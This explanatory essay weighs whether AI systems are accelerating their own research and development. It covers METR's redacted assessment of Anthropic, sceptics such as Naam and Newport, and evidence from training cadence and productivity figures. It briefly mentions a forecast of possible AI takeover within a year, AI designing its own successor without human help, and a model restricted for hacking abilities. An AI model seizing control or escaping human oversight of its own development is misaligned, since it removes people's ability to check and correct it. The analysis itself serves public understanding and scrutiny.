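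Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That motive is reasonable, but readers have to trust METR's judgement where they would normally examine its data. McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the research but says it is hard to tell by how much.

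In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This result may differ from Epoch's steady trend because the two cover different models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi), Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The curve bends upwards when unreleased models are included. He also lists Anthropic's recent estimates of at least 1.5, in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7, in a later card. These and METR's 1.9 are successive estimates of one acceleration, made as new models came in, not three separate increases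 in speed. The results may also differ because a company can improve faster than the frontier for a while by catching up with its rivals.

### Has an explosion begun?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and he called for a slowdown so that safety work could catch up. If the term covers any AI research that helps produce better AI, he is right. But in its June account, Anthropic used the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and said this hadn't happened yet. People who argue about whether recursive self-improvement has begun often disagree mainly because they use different definitions.

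The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve itself but doubts that the process will run away. In a guest post from September, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, he estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak, but much closer to the threshold. They estimated that research productivity rises by 9 per cent per index point, when 15 per cent would be enough. The two sceptical estimates of how much stronger the loop would have to be therefore differ by a factor of three or more.

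The economist Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons in the Noahpinion article *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. Naam argued that AI can still automate only short stretches of research, that returns diminish, and that further acceleration would take exponentially more computing power and money. He also saw no sign yet of faster progress. METR's report, which came out two months later, has weakened that last reason but not the others. Smith also describes work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has sped up but find that each further unit of progress costs more. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

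On the other side, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares AI research with mathematics. He says models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, and that one has now solved a Millennium Prize problem. He thinks AI research, like mathematics, rewards persistence in trying many fairly easy ideas, so machines could become extremely good at it just as suddenly. One weakness in the comparison is that software can check a proof cheaply, whereas a new way of training large models may need an expensive experiment before anyone knows whether it works.

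Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* raises a similar problem about training data. Companies can generate endless practice problems in mathematics and programming because answers in those fields are easier to check than to find. In areas without such checks, AI may have to learn from people or from real-world experience, which takes longer. An AI that is superb at AI research could therefore still be slow to master other fields.

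METR's report led several forecasters to move their predictions earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself sees a somewhat under 50% chance that a superintelligence able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He warns that some people are overreacting, and notes that small changes in the rate of acceleration greatly change the predicted date.

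The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the prospect of superintelligence in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. He says we have no idea how to build one, don't know whether it is possible, and are many key innovations away if it is. The laboratories reply that their models will discover the innovations themselves. Newport calls this reply a "warmed-over" version of a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s, and says it lets people talk about science-fiction scenarios without discussing technical details.

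The age of the idea doesn't count against it, and the companies have now published many technical details, which Newport doesn't discuss. But he has found a real gap in their case. The figures show AI carrying out and improving known kinds of research, not making a discovery on the scale of the Transformer, the design all the current leading models depend on. Anthropic answers that such discoveries come years apart and that most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This is probably true of recent progress. The dispute is over whether this kind of work is enough to reach superintelligence, and Anthropic admits that progress could stall until someone has another idea on the scale of the Transformer.

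Newport says his conversations with sources connected to the AI companies have increasingly convinced him that futurist ideas, more than commercial pressure, explain the companies' irresponsible behaviour, including the experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack. If he is right, O'Sullivan's explanation of the companies' warnings as a strategy for power is at best incomplete, because their leaders also believe what they say.

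### Which sceptical predictions have held up

Some doubts about AI self-improvement have held up poorly. The title of Chiang's 2021 essay, *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, is now wrong unless it means they won't do it alone. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a minor example from 2022, when researchers used AI to find more efficient ways of multiplying matrices, a basic operation in running AI models. Chollet's claim that brainpower was never a significant bottleneck in research also looks weaker, since adding artificial brainpower seems to have noticeably sped up Anthropic's progress.

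Even people who follow the field closely expected less. Todd judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers more productive, but probably not by enough to cause a large acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Other doubts have held up. Chollet and Chiang also said that no AI could build a better one by itself, and none has. Thorstad's bottlenecks have appeared, since people can't review code fast enough. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. Nobody has shown that AI can keep speeding up its own development without more computers, so diminishing returns could still outweigh the gains.

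Later evidence could settle some of this. Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the threshold is a 15 per cent rise in research productivity per index point, which would double productivity every five points. At their estimate of the current rate, doubling takes about eight points. Anthropic's employees reported twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If they are right and fewer than five points separate the two models, the loop has already passed the threshold. Direct measurements of research output would be a much better basis for this calculation than informal polls.

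The rounds of improvement would also have to get shorter. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October. Three models in about four months is fast, but the training runs may have overlapped, and we don't know how much each model contributed to the next. If AI were taking over its own development, we would expect each model to do more of the work on its successor and to finish it sooner. People would also have to do less of the planning, but at OpenAI they still do almost all of it.

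Safety measures will make the evidence harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. The computing power OpenAI allocated to one kind of training for Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week, and about 85 per cent of the freed capacity went to other models. Restrictions like these could slow work on the best models while research continues on the rest. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion or rule one out in advance, and that the evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. If publicly visible progress levels off in 2027, the feedback loop may have proved weak or the companies may have held it back, and outsiders would need the companies' internal records to find out which.
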